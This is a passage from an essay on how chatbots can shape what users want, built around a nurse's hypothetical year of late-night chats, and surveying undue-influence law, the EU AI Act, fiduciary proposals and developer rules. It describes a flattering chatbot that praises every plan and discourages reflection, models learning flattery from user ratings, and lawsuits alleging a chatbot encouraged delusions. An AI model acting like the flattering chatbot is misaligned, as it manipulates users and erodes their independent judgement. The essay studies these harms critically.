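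Like a chatbot company, a therapist who charges by the hour earns more if her clients keep coming back. But her professional duties limit what she may do to encourage this, and a good therapist hopes her clients will eventually manage without her. Sharma and colleagues compare chatbots with doctors, who greatly influence what patients understand and choose, and whose training and ethical codes are supposed to stop them from misusing that influence. A company's wish for profit doesn't alter Mara's ends by itself, but it does if it leads to a chatbot that keeps bringing her back to whatever plan she most enjoys discussing.

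A chatbot is a better adviser than a friend in one respect, because it has nothing at stake. It doesn't want Mara's job on the ward and won't envy her if the videos succeed. But a friend's stake in Mara's life also provides checks that nobody had to design. The friend has to work Mara's shifts if Mara leaves suddenly, and will hear about it for years if she regrets it. The friend also gets bored, and by the sixth retelling of the plan is likely to say that Mara should either do it or stop talking about it. Mara then has to find out whether she is serious. A chatbot can go through the plan a sixtieth time as readily as the first, even when Mara is least able to judge it.

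The differences that bear most directly on autonomy are endless availability and easy agreement, especially together. They can let a person develop a wish for months without hearing an objection. Ibrahim and colleagues found that after a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand them, and felt less need to discuss the matter further. Developers could change much of this by having chatbots raise objections and suggest that users sleep on a decision or ask someone who knows them.

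### Two versions of Mara's chatbot

Suppose Mara talks to a chatbot on about a hundred nights over a year, nearly always after late shifts, and by the end of it wants a large audience that knows her name.

In one version, the chatbot praises the idea whenever it comes up. When she describes a patient who thanked her, it says the story would make a wonderful clip. When she wonders if she is just tired, it replies that gifted people often doubt themselves. She asks whether leaving would be selfish, and it assures her that it wouldn't be. By spring she has stopped mentioning the plan to her sister, whose questions annoy her.

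The chatbot's influence on Mara looks undue, because whenever she began to assess her ambition, its reply gave her a reason to stop. Like Yaffe's robotic tutor, it also corrected her whenever her interest flagged. This is so even though she approves of the ambition, which fits her old wish for recognition, and even though the chatbot told her nothing outrageous and no single night's conversation changed her much. If she read all hundred conversations in one sitting, she might be dismayed to find that the chatbot had given the same answer to everything she said.

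In the other version, the chatbot points out that she mostly talks about quitting after late shifts, and asks how she feels about the idea on a day off. It tells her how little most people earn from videos. It asks what she enjoyed about her first clip, and she realises she liked hearing from people who had been too embarrassed to ask a doctor. It suggests talking to a nurse who left and one who came back, and it helps her film for a month before she decides anything. The chatbot doesn't bring up the plan in weeks when she doesn't mention it.

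This chatbot may have influenced her more than the flattering one, since without it she might never have worked out what she wanted. But she had to use her own judgement at each stage, and the chatbot would have helped her just as readily if she had decided to stay on the ward. Her ambition is about as much her own as if she had got it from her friend. The chatbot might still have nudged her slightly towards success on any given night, as the thinking partners did, so she would be wise to wait a few days before resigning.

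Real chatbots can behave in both ways, sometimes in the same conversation, and both could have contributed to Mara's ambition. The flattered Mara can reconsider her ambition too. She could show the conversations to her friend, ask the friend to argue the other side for once, and see whether she still wants the audience a month later.

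## Where law and AI developers draw the line

Judges, legislators and AI companies need rules that somebody can apply to a signature, a product or a chatbot's reply, even while philosophers disagree about which influences are undue. Most of these rules protect people from particular decisions, and they don't work as well when an influence has changed what a person wants.

### Gifts, trust and the burden of proof

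English courts have been undoing gifts and contracts made under undue influence for more than two centuries without defining the term. The leading modern case is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which settled eight appeals about wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts. Lord Nicholls began from an 1807 judgment in which Lord Eldon had looked at how the intention to make a gift "was produced". Lord Nicholls said that influence is undue when it would be unfair to treat the resulting consent as an expression of the person's free will, and he thought it impossible to be more precise. Like Dworkin's test, this one is historical and leaves largely open which influences are unacceptable.

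Someone who wants to undo a transaction normally has to prove that the influence was undue. If the other party threatened or pressed her, lawyers call this actual undue influence. But a person who trusts someone may agree to whatever he proposes without any pressure, and she will then have little to show a court. So judges let her prove two other things:

1. She placed trust and confidence in him, or he had gained ascendancy over her.
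2. The transaction calls for an explanation, because ordinary motives such as friendship or family feeling don't account for it.

The law presumes undue influence when a person challenging a gift or contract proves that the other party had influence over her and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The other party then has to produce evidence that she acted freely. For some relationships, such as doctor and patient or solicitor and client, the law assumes the influence, and she only has to prove that the transaction calls for an explanation. Without that requirement, every child's Christmas present to a parent would be suspect.

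A court can set a gift aside for undue influence even if the stronger party plotted nothing. In *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002), a frail retired teacher called Dennis Pritler had given £297,005, nearly 92 per cent of his liquid assets, to a neighbour who shopped and cooked for him. The trial judge found that he meant to give it. But the neighbour had never told him how much it came to or discussed what he would have left, and the Court of Appeal set the gift aside. The appeal judges relied on an older ruling that courts step in as a matter of public policy, to prevent abuse of such relationships, and not because the recipient has committed a wrong. The judgments in *Etridge* refer more to people taking unfair advantage, and scholars still dispute how much the doctrine depends on bad conduct.

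The older ruling, *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), comes closer than the others to a case about ends. Allen (2022) recounts that Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood, vowed poverty and obedience, and gave its Mother Superior much of the fortune she had inherited. She left in 1879 and sued six years later. The Court of Appeal presumed undue influence, and the Mother Superior could not rebut the presumption, largely because the sisterhood's rules kept members from seeking outside advice without her consent. Miss Allcard still lost because she had waited too long to sue.

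The judges doubted her gifts but not her vocation. They found that nobody had pressed her into the sisterhood. She chose the life as the best for herself and was, in her own word, "infatuated" with it. But she gave her property away because she had come to want a life without property. Doubting the gifts is odd if the devotion that led to them was her own. If it wasn't, losing the choice of how to live harmed her more than losing the money.

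One way to make sense of the decision is that she may have begun with an end of her own and then lost the means to reconsider it. Lord Justice Bowen thought the court should examine her condition when she made each gift, as well as when she first took on the duties that led to it. By the time she made the gifts, she couldn't freely consult outsiders, and when she spoke of leaving, the Mother Superior told her that she belonged to the sisterhood for life. But the only remedy the court could have given her was the return of her railway stock. Lord Bingham wanted the rules in *Etridge* to be "clear, simple and practically operable", and they couldn't be if courts had to decide which of a woman's loyalties were really hers.

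Allen objects that the requirement of ordinary motives works badly for believers. Religious motives may fully explain a gift to a convent that ordinary motives can't. In an Australian case, a woman gave her $87,000 home to a Hare Krishna community although its leaders had told her that the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood their teaching. The court still set the gift aside. The objection extends beyond religion, since any new end makes some of a person's choices look strange to people who don't share it. Mara's sister, for example, can't find an ordinary motive for the money Mara spends on cameras. The requirement can identify a choice worth looking into, but its oddness is poor evidence that somebody else is behind it.

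### Trusting a chatbot

People confide in chatbots much as they do in doctors and priests, so legal scholars have begun to ask whether the doctrine covers them. Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, point out that courts have generally applied it to influence between humans, whereas AI systems pursue purposes that humans define for them. This may not prevent the doctrine from applying to AI. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that existing law can already attribute an AI system's conduct to the people and companies behind it, and propose factors for deciding when to treat that conduct as intentional. A presumption based on trust may not require intent, since Pritler's neighbour lost the money without any finding that she had schemed to get it.

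Suppose Mara, after her hundred nights with the flattering chatbot, pays its maker £15,000 for a course on building an audience. If a court were willing to extend the doctrine, she could show that she trusted the chatbot and that the purchase calls for an explanation, which a £15 subscription would not, any more than the Christmas present did. The company would then have to show that she acted freely. A message in which the chatbot advised her to talk to someone she knew might not be enough, because the House of Lords accepted that a person can take advice, understand exactly what she is doing and still be acting under another's influence.

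If Mara buys nothing and only resigns from the hospital, the doctrine is of little use to her, because she has made no bargain with the company and a court can't restore an ambition she has lost.

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has to put another person's interests first. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks argues that a company should owe a fiduciary's duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality when it deploys an AI system that invites this kind of trust, for instance as a therapist or companion. Whether the company owes these duties would depend on how it markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself, and how people actually rely on it. The duty of loyalty would bar the company from exploiting a user's emotional reliance, and the company couldn't escape that duty through its terms of service. Marks thinks courts could begin imposing these duties now, without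 new legislation.

These duties would apply throughout the relationship, so they could cover a companion that keeps reviving Mara's ambition because talking about it keeps her subscribed. They come closer to protecting ends than anything in *Etridge*. But a loyal adviser has to know the client's interests, which is difficult when her wants are changing. Mara was a nurse and is becoming a video maker, and advice that is loyal to one may be the opposite of advice that is loyal to the other. Trust law has no formula for choosing between them, though a human trustee at least usually has a document stating the trust's purpose.

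### Distorted behaviour and significant harm

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5 covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, all of the following must also be true:

- The technique has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour.
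- It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

A second clause bans systems that distort behaviour harmfully by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation.

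A regulator doesn't have to prove that anybody wanted to distort people's behaviour, because the effect is enough. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give the example of a well-being chatbot that leads some users to exercise dangerously hard, which can break the ban even if its provider never intended this. The ban's word "purposefully" still implies some intent, so a company could argue that a chatbot that learned flattery from users' ratings does nothing on purpose. The guidelines largely answer this argument by accepting that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone wanting it to, but they don't bind the courts.

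For influence on ends, the bigger obstacle is showing harm. The Act's preamble mainly covers damage to health and finances, although it allows that harm can build up over time, so a hundred small conversations might count together. If Mara resigns and runs through her savings, she has an arguable case. But if the videos pay as well as nursing and she is happy, it is hard to identify a significant harm, no matter how much of her ambition came from the chatbot, unless living by somebody else's end is itself a harm. A regulator who took that view would have to find that Mara had been harmed even though she is content.

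Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, argue that the Act fits companion chatbots badly because of its assumptions about timing, intention and relationships. They also describe "emergent vulnerabilities", which develop during the interaction. Mara had no disability and wasn't poor when she first opened the app, but after six months she may depend on its approval, and a list of vulnerabilities drawn up in advance will tend not to cover her.

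Other reviews have also found gaps in the law. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, reports tests of Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI and concludes that EU law leaves some of the risks uncovered. Tech Policy Press' *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* finds significant gaps in British law in all four scenarios it considers. In one, an imagined companion gradually reinforces one ideology until its user becomes more intolerant. American states have started with simpler duties. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, California requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the bot isn't human when a reasonable person might think otherwise, to maintain protocols for preventing suicide, and to remind minors to take breaks. These are sensible precautions, but Mara would have learned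 nothing from the disclosure because she always knew she was talking to software.

Cass Sunstein proposes a right against manipulation, most fully in his 2025 book on the subject. He treats manipulation as a form of trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice. He doubts that a legal ban on all manipulation in this sense would work, because it would be vague and would cover much of ordinary life. He would start with the worst practices, such as hidden charges and subscriptions that are nearly impossible to cancel, through which companies in effect steal people's money or time.

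Theft is a good model for those practices because the victims wanted to keep what they lost. It suits influence on people's ends less well. Whoever fitted Mara's device took her old devotion to the ward, but she no longer misses it. The general moral right behind Sunstein's proposal would cover her because it concerns respect for people's capacity to choose, but the part he thinks legislators can safely enact first probably would not.

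### Rules that developers give their models

AI companies can go further than legislators, because they can instruct a model about individual replies. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and to appeal to emotions only where this is accurate and relevant. As a rule of thumb, it says that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and Claude can just write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve.

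OpenAI's Model Spec, as of the end of 2025, prohibits models from steering users in pursuit of the models' own agendas, whether by psychological manipulation, by concealing relevant facts or by stressing some viewpoints and omitting others. It also warns against flattery and tells models to support users' ties with other people.

Both documents cover more than single decisions. A rule against encouraging dependence concerns a relationship, and a rule against steering applies to goals as much as to purchases. Each also has weak points that philosophers would recognise. The rule about agendas resembles Garnett's concern with foreign wills, but a chatbot that agrees with everything has no agenda, so the separate rule about flattery has to cover that case. The rule of thumb about disclosure resembles the view that manipulation is hidden influence, so it may miss flattery, which is often open.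 Asking whether someone would endorse their reliance on reflection is Frankfurt's test in a new setting, and the flattered Mara would seem to pass it, since by spring she endorsed her reliance wholeheartedly.

A more practical objection is that the companies write these rules, interpret them and profit from the product. A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, particularly where users give higher ratings to replies the rule discourages.

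Courts may put some outside pressure on AI developers. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. None of the main allegations is that ChatGPT gave someone a new ambition. But if the suits succeed, companies will have more reason to study how long relationships with chatbots affect users, and they might also find changes in users' ends.

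### Asking questions instead of nudging

Some researchers would rather redesign the systems than forbid bad behaviour. In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025) argues that life is becoming so complicated that people who refuse AI advice may be unable to act effectively, while those who accept it may end up living by priorities that aren't their own. He fears that AI systems built on nudges would constantly steer everybody towards whatever the designers thought best. He proposes instead an assistant that works like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students have faced the main questions and doesn't mind if they reach a different answer from hers.

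His reason is that a question can lead someone to change her mind by her own standards, no matter who asked it. He judges the question by whether it brings her closer to what he calls erotetic equilibrium, a state in which her judgement would survive an appropriate range of further questions. He imagines ordering dinner in a hurry. Without any prompting, he picks fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, as he would have after long thought. If a banner shows him what is popular today, he fears missing out and orders something he wouldn't have chosen on reflection. The banner moves him away from equilibrium, even though it removes none of his options and contains no lies.

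Under this proposal, Mara's assistant would be something like her second chatbot, which asked how she felt, on her days off, about quitting. Koralus admits that questions can also manipulate, since "the sophist can superficially resemble the philosopher". He therefore requires that the assistant itself be seeking the truth, which would exclude a chatbot whose questions all led to the answer its maker wanted.

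It doesn't deal with an end already in place. Sally could have answered a tutor's questions at length and still wanted to kill George, because equilibrium is a form of coherence and her implanted values were coherent. There is also no neutral way to settle which questions are appropriate. Koralus says nobody can ever answer this completely, and he leaves it largely to communities of inquirers whose questions a user can choose to adopt. If Mara's ambition leads her to adopt the questions of people who have left nursing to make videos, her assistant will test her plans thoroughly but may never ask whether she should want an audience.

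His proposal also has an accountability problem. He objects to personalised nudges partly because, if everybody gets a different one, the public has no shared experience to criticise. But his own assistants would be highly personalised and strictly private. He would reply that each person owns and controls her own assistant. That makes a real difference to whom the assistant acts for, but it would still be hard for anyone to notice if thousands of assistants were pushing their users in the same direction.

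That control suggests another remedy, which is to let people inspect an influence and undo it. A developer could show Mara what the chatbot remembers about her plans, how often it raised them unprompted and how rarely it disagreed, and let her delete it all. This would be cheap to build and would help most in the early weeks. Later, she would still have her ambition after deleting the chatbot's memory, just as people on X kept following the accounts that a ranked feed had led them to. She would also be judging the record by standards that the conversations had shaped.

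### Protecting people who haven't asked for it

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that neither consent nor disclosure shows that a decision is a person's own. Someone who has gradually handed their judgement to a chatbot may be entirely satisfied with the arrangement. The researchers want systems to keep alternatives visible, support a user's reasoning without supplying the conclusion, and never present one option as the caring one. They also want systems to notice signs of growing attachment, such as a narrowing social life, and intervene gently before the user sees any problem.

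They are wary of paternalism and oppose special restrictions based only on membership of a vulnerable group, because a label such as "elderly" or "mentally ill" becomes an excuse to ignore what people say they need. They want a system to respond to the immediate situation, infer as little as possible and let its assessments expire.

But their own proposal is open to the same charge. One of their principles is that a system should strengthen people's relationships with other humans. Most users would probably welcome that. But if a man has thought about it and prefers books, solitude and an hour with a chatbot, the software would keep nudging him towards a sociable life he didn't want, on the grounds that his satisfaction proved nothing. This protection would be an attempt to change his ends. The same complaint applies to any developer that discourages reliance it considers unhealthy.

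Open disagreement is easier to defend than quiet steering. A chatbot can tell a user once that he seems to be seeing fewer people, and drop the subject if he says he likes it that way. This leaves the decision to him, but it will fail some people who are in trouble and say they are fine, as the Mara who stopped talking to her sister probably would have.

Xu and colleagues distrust group rules but make an exception for minors, because the main risk to them may never show up in any one conversation. Thousands of pleasant exchanges with an AI companion that never tires or objects could teach a child what to expect from a friend before she can question those expectations. An adult can complain that a protective rule overrides her ends, but a ten-year-old has fewer settled ends to override. Adults also already decide much of what she sees so that she can choose for herself later.
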